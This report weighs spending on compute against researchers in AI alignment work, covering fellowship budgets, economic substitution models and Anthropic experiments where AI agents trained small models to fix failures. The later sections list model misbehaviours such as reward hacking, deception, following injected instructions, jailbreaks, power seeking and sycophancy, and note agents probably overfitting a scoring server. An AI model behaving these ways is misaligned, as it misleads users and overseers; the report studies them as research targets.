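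Within about half a year, MATS quadrupled the maximum compute per technical fellow but raised pay by only 28%. Some of the compute increase may go unspent, because the winter compute figure is a limit.

MATS's winter ratio is nearly three times Anthropic's because Anthropic pays its fellows much more. The two programmes offer technical fellows almost the same amount of compute, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that MATS fellows do more compute-intensive research. MATS also covers travel, housing, office space and weekday meals, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. If those cost $3,000 a month per fellow, including them would lower MATS's winter ratio from 2.5 to 1.7.

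An allowance of $15,000 a month rents about 5,000 H100-hours, enough to run almost seven H100s continuously. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use four GPUs, usually slower ones, for days at a time. Anthropic accepts fellows with no PhD or machine-learning experience, so a newcomer to alignment may have several times the compute of a doctoral student in the same field.

Neither allowance shows how a researcher would choose to divide the money. A fellow who needs only $2,000 of compute presumably can't take the other $13,000 as pay or use it to hire an assistant. The allowance may cost Anthropic less than it appears, since fellows mostly work with open models and public interfaces, and whatever they spend on Claude goes back to the company.

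Both programmes also recruit staff. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work there full-time. The papers are therefore only part of what the spending on pay and compute buys.

### Larger grants

Bigger funders publish much less about how grantees divide their money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads an international fund for alignment research, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. When the fund launched, the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits alongside the grants. If researchers received all those credits, they got about 19 pence of compute for every pound of grant money. Compute's share could be higher, since grants can pay for it too.

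The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lets researchers use its computing cluster for free. As of September 2025, the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs and staff to support users. At $1.35 per GPU-hour, running all of the GPUs for a year would be worth about $3 million, as much as a year of stipends for 15 Anthropic fellows. A professor whose students rely on the cluster could therefore have a grant budget that includes no compute. But CAIS was accepting new outside applicants only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

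Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its staff encourage grantees to plan both larger compute budgets and higher salaries, so its advice favours neither. In 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million on a call for technical proposals that included quick grants solely for model queries.

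Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. About a third of the money is therefore on hold until Resolution knows more about whether it is short of staff or compute. That seems sensible for a new group, because its founders can't yet know how many good researchers will accept a job.

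Funders can also earmark money for compute. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for its compute budget, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. Epoch AI studies trends in AI rather than alignment, and it may also spend some of the general support on compute.

### The case for spending on senior people

Many people who run or fund alignment groups think the field most needs experienced researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The main problem for technical organisations was a lack of senior staff to supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so a group can't grow quickly with money alone.

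This makes organisations extremely selective. They hire people who can work with little supervision, and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Promising beginners then struggle to get the experience they need to become mentors. More compute wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse if a senior person had to check each new experiment.

Many interviewees also expected AI to raise the value of experience. Senior engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. Organisations still wanted people who could run experiments for an existing research plan, but most technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine work.

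MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees made each point. John Teichman alone conducted the interviews and wrote the analysis. The interviews were about hiring, so they can't show whether projects need people more than compute, which the Georgetown survey was meant to measure. MATS also trains researchers and asks for donations to train more, so a shortage of skilled people strengthens its case for funding. It hasn't formally checked how accurate a similar report from 2024 turned out to be.

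This shortage of mentors may not show up in fellowship budgets. MATS fellows can expect at least one hour a week with a mentor. Anthropic offers established technical leaders the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year to spend up to six months moving into AI research. At the top rate, about $240 an hour, 12 hours of mentoring would cost about $2,900, less than a fifth of one month's maximum compute allowance at MATS. Because few people can do the job at any price, mentors could be the programme's scarcest resource and still account for a tiny part of its costs.

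Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a more detailed argument for senior people. He divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

1. Carrying out a specified task, such as running a known test on a new model.
2. Open-ended technical work, such as designing a test for a particular ability.
3. Turning a vague worry into a precise question.
4. Deciding which research directions matter.

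In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the first kind within six to 12 months. He expected it to help much less with the third, perhaps doubling its speed over 18 months, because someone still has to judge whether the precise question captures the original worry. For example, a researcher could define deception in a way that is easy to test and then spend a large compute budget measuring something harmless.

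He concludes that funders should stop paying people to implement experiments and invest in researchers with good judgement. He admits that his quantitative evidence on the third kind of work is limited, and AI has progressed quickly since March. His argument is also more about whom to hire than how much compute to give them.

A February 2026 survey about AI is weaker support for this position than it might seem. The 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and most were leaders or prominent thinkers in the field. The published summary lists talent, rather than funding, as the binding constraint on AI safety, but none of the reported questions dealt with what limits the field. The organisers drew the claim from memos that attendees wrote for the event, and they didn't report how many memos agreed.

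The remark also compares talent with funding in general. Someone could agree that the field has plenty of money but too few good researchers, and still want to give the existing researchers more GPUs. The survey asked which areas should get significantly more resources, which was the closest it came to asking about research budgets. Only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. Since respondents could choose only three areas, this doesn't mean the rest wanted less technical research.

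Organisations that are hiring have a reason to emphasise a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and links to job listings. A recruitment post from its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes the same argument about grant evaluators. But the organisation had to extend its application deadline because too few people applied, which is better evidence of a shortage than the post's title.

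### The case for spending on compute

Resolution makes the most ambitious argument for compute. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to work on alignment. At its launch, Resolution argued that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, too soon to rely on small groups that exchange ideas every six months. AI can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, so the founders want to explore many lines of research at once. They expect most of their impact to come from successful automation, which "means lots of tokens". They planned to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the early work succeeded.

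Resolution's founders want to buy something quite different from a frontier company's cluster. They plan to spend on tokens for AI reasoning and on GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, and they rule out large training runs. They want many of those tokens for work that another group might hire a research assistant to do, but a budget would count them as compute.

The Center for AI Safety wants compute for a more traditional reason. It argues that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and that many researchers outside industry can't do this research because the models are too expensive and difficult to run. Anca Dragan reportedly gave a similar reason for joining Google DeepMind. Hiring more researchers doesn't solve this problem if the only models they can run are too small to show the behaviour they want to study.

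Even people who want more compute don't think compute alone is enough. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers is one obstacle to spending money in the field, and that its own recruitment may worsen it. It doesn't plan to take on beginners who need a lot of mentoring. It also says that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing.

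The two sides disagree more about how far compute can make up for limited judgement. A researcher with little compute has to pick one experiment carefully, while one with more can try ten and see which works. Africa accepts that this partly works in machine learning, where brute force can replace some human intuition. He reports a view that it works less well in theoretical research, because it's hard to check whether an abstract version of a problem omits something important. If that is right, extra compute should help most in projects that can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

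### Whether large compute bills are good value

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, have argued online about whether safety researchers spend too freely on compute. One critic was comfortable with spending $10 on an experiment in a promising area, but asked what discovery would justify spending $50,000. The critic estimated that the best global health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000 to $10,000.

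One objection is that a single researcher's annual pay is well above the sums that worried the critic. The critic answered that some compute bills exceed a high annual salary within a month, and that people think harder about creating a job than about running an experiment. An organisation usually writes a job description, interviews several candidates and checks references before hiring anyone, while a researcher with a generous compute allowance may be able to start an equally expensive experiment in an afternoon.

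Another participant doubted that any safety project could be worth doing but not worth an extra $10,000 in compute, because staff usually cost far more. The fellowship figures support this for small compute bills. An Anthropic fellow's pay for four months is about $66,700, so $10,000 of compute adds 15%, which would rule out only a project that was barely worthwhile to begin with. But the full compute allowance of $60,000 adds 90%, and at that level staff no longer cost far more than compute.

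A third participant would give very little charitable money to compute-based experiments of any size. This person argued that AI companies already run many of them, and that experiments on today's models can't show how to control a system whose abilities suddenly outgrow its alignment. The first argument is weaker if the aim is to check the companies' own claims, because someone independent has to run those tests. The second, if correct, is also a reason not to pay the people who design such experiments, so it doesn't support moving money from compute to staff.

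The critic's concern about scrutiny is easier to act on. Researchers could run a small version of an experiment first, then have to justify spending the rest of the money. In the comparison of long agent tasks, 200 trials of each model would cost $2,000 in total. If neither model misbehaved, the researchers could be fairly confident that each does so in less than about 1.5% of such tasks. Another $21,000 would bring the total to 2,300 trials of each model, and if there was still no misbehavior, the limit would fall to about 0.13%.

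The extra certainty might not be worth more than five weeks of a fellow's pay for a model that few people use. But if a model handles a million such tasks a day, a 1.5% rate would mean 15,000 incidents daily and a 0.13% rate 1,300, so the larger test could easily be worth the money.

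## How economists estimate whether compute can replace researchers

A research group with a fixed budget produces the most when an extra dollar of compute would add as much output as an extra dollar of staff time. If another $1,000 of compute would add more than another $1,000 of staff time, the group should move money from staff to compute until both would add the same amount. Each move gains less than the one before, because the group has already run its most promising experiments and has fewer people left to design and interpret new ones.

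A research group has split its budget well when an extra dollar of compute produces as much research as an extra dollar of staff time, whether the split is 10/90 or 90/10. If the extra dollar of compute reliably produces more, the group is spending too little on compute.

The best split between compute and researchers changes when their prices change, and how much it changes depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists call this ease of replacement the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

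### A formula for research output

A common way to model this is the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the amount of research the group produces.
- K is the amount of compute it uses.
- L is the amount of labour, for example in researcher-months.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the percentage by which the group should raise its compute per researcher when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

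When one input becomes cheaper, the group should spend a larger share of its budget on it if σ is above 1, meaning the inputs are substitutes, and a smaller share if σ is below 1, meaning they are complements. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and the best shares stay the same whatever the prices. At σ = 0 the group needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

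The budget rule and this formula together give the best split. Let r be the price of a unit of compute and w the price of a unit of labour.

1. A dollar buys 1/r units of compute, so the last dollar on compute adds (∂F/∂K)/r, where ∂F/∂K is the output from one more unit. The rule sets this equal to (∂F/∂L)/w.
2. In this formula, ∂F/∂K divided by ∂F/∂L is (γ/(1−γ)) × (K/L)^(−1/σ). By the rule, it must equal r/w.
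3. Solving for the quantities gives K/L = (γ/(1−γ))^σ × (w/r)^σ.
4. Multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into spending:

compute spending ÷ labour spending = (γ/(1−γ))^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1)

### A million dollars when compute gets cheaper

Suppose a group has $1 million and its best split is $300,000 for compute and $700,000 for staff. Then the price of compute halves. This doubles w/r, the ratio of wages to the price of compute, so the ratio of compute spending to staff spending changes from 3/7 to 3/7 × 2^(σ−1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff.

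| σ | Best compute share | Compute, relative to before | Staff, relative to before | Gain in output | Gain if the group keeps the 30/70 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 3.1 times | 0.77 times | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 2 times | the same | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 20% | 18% |
| 0 | 18% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 18% | none |

In the third row the group uses about 55% more compute but spends less on it, and hires with the savings.

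Keeping the old budget split loses little output unless σ is close to zero, but acting on a wrong guess about σ can lose much more. A group that believes σ is 2 will raise compute to 46% of its budget and cut staff by 23%. If σ is really 0, the extra compute is useless without those people, and output falls by 23% even though compute got cheaper. If the group believes σ is 0 when it is really 2, its output rises by 18% instead of 30%. A funder who doesn't know σ therefore has a good reason to move money towards compute slowly.

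A σ below 1 also limits how much output can grow when only one input increases. At σ = 0.5, unlimited compute would raise this group's output by at most 43% if its staff stayed the same.

All of this assumes that the 30/70 split was right at the start, which σ alone can't show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the result that, in an organisation that splits its budget well, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from a 1% increase in that input. Here, 1% more compute costs $3,000 and adds 0.3% to output, while 1% more staff costs $7,000 and adds 0.7%, so each adds 0.1% per $1,000. If the organisation splits its budget badly, the shares show only how much its managers believed each input would add.

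### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, from what AI companies bought as prices changed. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development without more chips. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute would eventually hold back even an unlimited number of these systems.

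They collected 27 firm-years of data (one company in one year) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Taking logarithms of step 3 gives a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu let the constant differ between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time.

Whitfill and Wu relied on a lot of guesswork for their data. Their headcounts included all employees, because the source didn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. They used GPU rental rates for the price of compute and guessed which chips each company was using. Their method also assumes that companies pay market prices and can freely adjust how much labor and compute they use. In practice, a company may get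 chips through a partnership with an investor, pay staff mostly in shares, or be unable to train new employees as fast as it could hire them.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. In the budget example, the best share to spend on compute would rise from 30% to 56%.

In the second model, the input is the number of experiments near frontier scale that a company can run. If researchers must test ideas at, say, 1% of the size of the largest training run, each experiment needs more compute as that run grows. Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to count these experiments, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without more experiments.

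### Why the two estimates disagree

The same purchases can produce both answers. In a hypothetical example, the price of a FLOP halves over a few years, wages stay the same, and a company's largest training run grows tenfold. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, each using 1% as much compute as the largest run, so its research compute per researcher also grows tenfold.

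In the first model, the price of compute halves and the company uses ten times as much per researcher. That looks like a very strong response to price, with σ = ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 3.3. In the second model, each experiment needs ten times as many FLOPs at half the price, so it costs five times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, so σ is zero.

The choice between the economic models therefore depends on whether researchers need larger experiments when the largest AI models grow. The price data can't settle this, because companies could have bought more compute either to take advantage of low prices or to keep up with larger AI models.

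The first estimate is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu made it. The last column applies each value to the budget example.

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with experiments as the input | Best compute share, using the first σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 | 56% |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 | 51% |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 | 38% |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 | 28% |

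Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every version, but one version gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.89. Because this is below 1, it implies that compute and researchers are weak complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, which is too large to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

### The fixed ratio of research to training compute

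Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a serious problem for the second model. It means the number of experiments near frontier scale never changes, so the study can't measure how companies adjust that number to prices. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which leaves only headcount to explain. An estimate near zero then means that headcount hardly varied with relative prices after accounting for the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot over time.

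The ratio of one to three was probably far too low. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest of R&D compute therefore cost three to nine times as much as the final runs. The ratio in FLOPs is probably lower, since experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer. The original figure may also have counted some experiments as "training". Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two.

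If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error changes only the constant in the regression, but a ratio that changes over time distorts the results. GPT-5's final training run was smaller even though OpenAI's research budget was growing, which suggests that the company's ratio changed quickly just after the study period.

If the invented company had responded to more expensive experiments by running half as many per researcher, σ in the second model would be ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or 0.43. An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would not detect this reduction.

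### Whether experiments have to grow

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) argues that they may not, because researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller experiments. Davidson adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments near frontier scale are possible now than ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

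One reader answered that individual companies may have kept up even if the world as a whole hasn't. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of the model's size by spending 50% more. This matters because the leading companies probably make much of the progress.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. A study of American factories put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights on compute and labour, that value would mean that unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold with today's compute. Davidson finds this limit implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make each run more efficient, while factories have few comparable options. These are judgements about what researchers could do,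 informed by conversations with some of them, and Davidson still expects compute to become a real constraint eventually.

### What the 2026 papers add

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. They propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Because that would be expensive, companies could instead run the experiment with AI agents in place of human staff, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

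The survey would be cheap, but doubling compute may be too small a change to ask about. In the budget example, twice the compute with the same staff raises output by 26% if σ is 2 and by 18% if σ is 0.5. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell those apart. Ten times the compute would raise output by 172% in the first case and 37% in the second. That difference is much easier to notice, though managers may find a tenfold increase harder to imagine.

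*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models a different use of compute, running AI researchers, and leaves out the compute for their experiments. In the model, AI and human work add together on any task that AI can do, so compute can fully replace people on those tasks. Tasks that only humans can do still limit total output, because the tasks are complements.

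Tadepalli sets σ between tasks at 0.61, a value taken from an existing model of AI automation, and tests a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output to at most about six times what human researchers could produce alone. If it can do a quarter, the limit is about double. Buying compute for AI agents could therefore be worthwhile up to a point that depends on how many tasks the agents can do.

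The choice of σ accounts for only 2% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. σ could still matter for a research budget, because the model excludes experiments, which are the reason Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. In most of the model's simulations, the efficiency of AI labour is also the tighter limit on progress.

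### Whether the estimates apply to alignment

All of these estimates and models concern research that makes AI more capable, mostly at companies. No comparable estimate exists for alignment research. It would be hard to derive one from published alignment budgets, because fellowships usually set separate, fixed amounts for pay and compute, and some groups use donated machines.

Alignment research could differ in either direction. Theory and work on small open models need little compute, but experiments on behaviour that only the most capable models show would need more compute as the frontier advances.

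The costs of different experiments wouldn't all grow at the same rate. A test on an open model of fixed size gets cheaper as compute does. The cost of querying the largest models depends on their size. If companies increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, a run with 100 times the compute produces a model only ten times as large, which costs ten times as much per token to run. The cost of pre-training experiments at a fixed fraction of the largest run grows as fast as the cost of that run.

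The table again uses the $1 million budget, under the assumptions that the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, and that AI companies pass the lower price on to customers. The two values of σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between experiments and staff, are illustrative.

| Type of experiment | New cost of one experiment | Best compute share if σ = 0.5 | Best compute share if σ = 2 |
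|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on an open model of fixed size | 0.5 times | 23% | 46% |
| Queries to the largest models | 1.6 times | 35% | 21% |
| Training at a fixed fraction of the largest run | 5 times | 49% | 8% |

To use the table, a funder needs to know both σ and the type of experiment its grantees run. If σ is 0.5, a funder whose grantees must keep up with the frontier should spend more than twice as large a share of its budget on compute as one whose grantees use small open models. If σ is 2, the funder of frontier work should give up most of the experiments and pay for people who can learn more from the rest.

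The formula also treats all labour as alike, which may not suit alignment research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes one future in which AI speeds up capabilities research two years before it speeds up alignment, because alignment needs new concepts and gives less clear feedback. In another, alignment advances quickly while capabilities research waits for more compute. In Tadepalli's terms, AI can do a smaller share of alignment tasks in the first future, so compute for agents would reach its limit sooner. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable AI is. If that paper is right, extra AI labour would also be less valuable.

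Few independent groups will face the choice in the table's last row. At $3 per H100-hour, one percent of GPT-4's training compute would cost about $440,000, and one percent of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $21 million. Most groups will work with open models or paid queries, for which the best compute share in this example is between 21% and 46%.

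## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Economists have had to use companies' purchases to infer how well compute replaces researchers. Anthropic has tested this more directly by having AI agents work on alignment problems and comparing their results with people's.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments by itself. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early one that fine-tunes a model to fix a given safety failure with very little human input. Two larger studies, each with a human baseline, followed in April and August 2026.

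### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, imitated that situation with two small models. The teacher, a model with 500 million parameters, labelled examples, some of them wrongly. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on those labels. If the student copied the mistakes, it would end up no better than its teacher. The research problem was to find a training method that let the student do better by drawing on what it already knew.

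The examples were pairs of chatbot answers, and the models had to pick the one people preferred. Each training method got a score:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

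Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 within five days. The agents could train models, post findings to a shared forum, copy each other's code and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in GPU time and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

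Wen and colleagues don't put a price on the human work. As an illustration, suppose both researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, which is what Anthropic paid researchers in the August study:

2 researchers × 7 days × 8 hours × $150 = $16,800

On that assumption, the agents cost about the same as the researchers and closed four times as much of the gap. But the researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the older methods, so some of the $16,800 helped pay for the agents' result. We don't know what the two researchers would have achieved with another $18,000.

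The $18,000 also leaves out the work of setting up the problem. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into building datasets that would be hard to game. If that had taken two people a month, it would have cost about $48,000 more at the same hourly rate. A group can avoid most of this expense by reusing the published code and data, unless it is working on a new problem.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some of their 0.97 score probably came from fitting that test. Results on new data are a fairer measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

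### Ten alignment failures

In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten ways a model can misbehave and, for each, a small open model (about 2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
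| Deception | Contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their race or sex | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
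| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and made about 160 attempts to fix it. In each attempt, an agent looked at the results so far, described a new training method and used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then scored the model. The agents weren't allowed to use training data written by a more capable model, which would have been an easy way to pass on good behaviour.

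The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero.

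For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, but they couldn't see its score and use it to improve the idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

On deception, according to Anthropic, the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the six human ideas averaged 20%. The agents' lead is much smaller against the best human idea, which closed about 68%.

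The number of attempts also matters. In the main run on deception, the agents tried 163 methods, compared with six human ideas. Even if the agents' methods had been no better on average, the best of all 169 would have come from an agent 96% of the time. The scoring also put anyone with only one attempt at a disadvantage, because a method that damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. Every human idea scored zero on three of the seven failures, while an agent that got a zero could find the fault and try again.

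Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this wasn't a direct comparison. They think the study supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. The study is stronger evidence for the value of cheap repeated attempts than for the claim that agents have better ideas.

### What $4 an hour leaves out

Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The $4 covers only the agent's use of Claude, not the GPU. In late November, EconoTimes listed an H200 at $6.88 an hour. If each agent kept one H200 for the whole run, the cost would rise to about $11 an hour. A researcher would then cost 14 times as much as an agent, instead of 38 times. The researcher would also need a GPU to run experiments.

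At those prices, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $2,600, the same as 17 hours of a researcher's time. That is still cheap, because a person would struggle to run and analyse 160 training experiments in 17 hours.

GPUs take up a larger share of the cost when the models are bigger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had agents work on all ten failures at once in two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each run used 12 agents for a week, with eight H100s per agent. That comes to about 16,000 GPU-hours per run, or $48,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. At $4 an hour each, the agents would cost about $8,000.

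Much of the GPU time on the larger model produced no improvement. The agents found their best method 80 hours before the end of the run, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. Stopping the run when they found it would have saved about $23,000 on GPUs.

These comparisons suggest that once agents make research labour cheap, a group spends most of its budget on experiments, at least when the models are large. None of them gives an elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, which would require results from several mixes of the two.

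### Whether the methods work on larger models

Both studies were affordable mainly because they used small models. Training took minutes or hours, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. The savings matter much less if the resulting methods fail on the models people actually use.

One of the agents' better methods had scored 0.78 on the original problem. In April, Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the fault lay in how they applied the method, since they tried only one simple way of getting the large model to state its preferences.

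The August methods did better. For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the agents' method to train another model, 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and tested it on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over in all ten cases. But the biggest jump was from about 3 billion parameters to 14 billion, which is still small enough to run on a single H100, so the result doesn't show that the methods would work on a frontier model.

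The August agents also had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have helped. To test this, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, each team with a single benchmark. Every team did well on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three others. The April agents had worked with a single dataset, so they may have found methods that depended on its peculiarities. However, their best method's success on mathematics counts against this explanation.

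Anthropic has also tried agents on one of its own recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best training set had only about 2,400 examples.

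This is the best evidence so far that agents can do useful alignment work on a very capable model, but it is a narrow test. The agent chose its best attempt using the same automated audit that produced the 65%. The audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full training also has to address other problems.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested methods from different places in the agents' rankings in simulated conversations, where another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The conversations were rated from 1 to 10, with lower ratings being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so in both tests the winning method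 scored about the same as the one near the middle.

The methods also had side effects. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### How much direction the agents needed

In April, some human guidance made the agents more productive. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different but vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for agents that had them. The agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed research procedure or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in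 advance.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs from ideas the human researchers had submitted and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. These agents explored a wider range of methods at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the unguided teams finished slightly ahead.

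The two results are easier to reconcile if variety, rather than expertise, helped in April. A vague hint kept each agent in its own area without telling it what to do there. The August ideas were detailed instructions, which the agents could abandon after a fair try. Someone could write nine vague hints in an hour, while each August idea took up to eight hours, or $1,200 at the researchers' rate, and brought no measurable gain.

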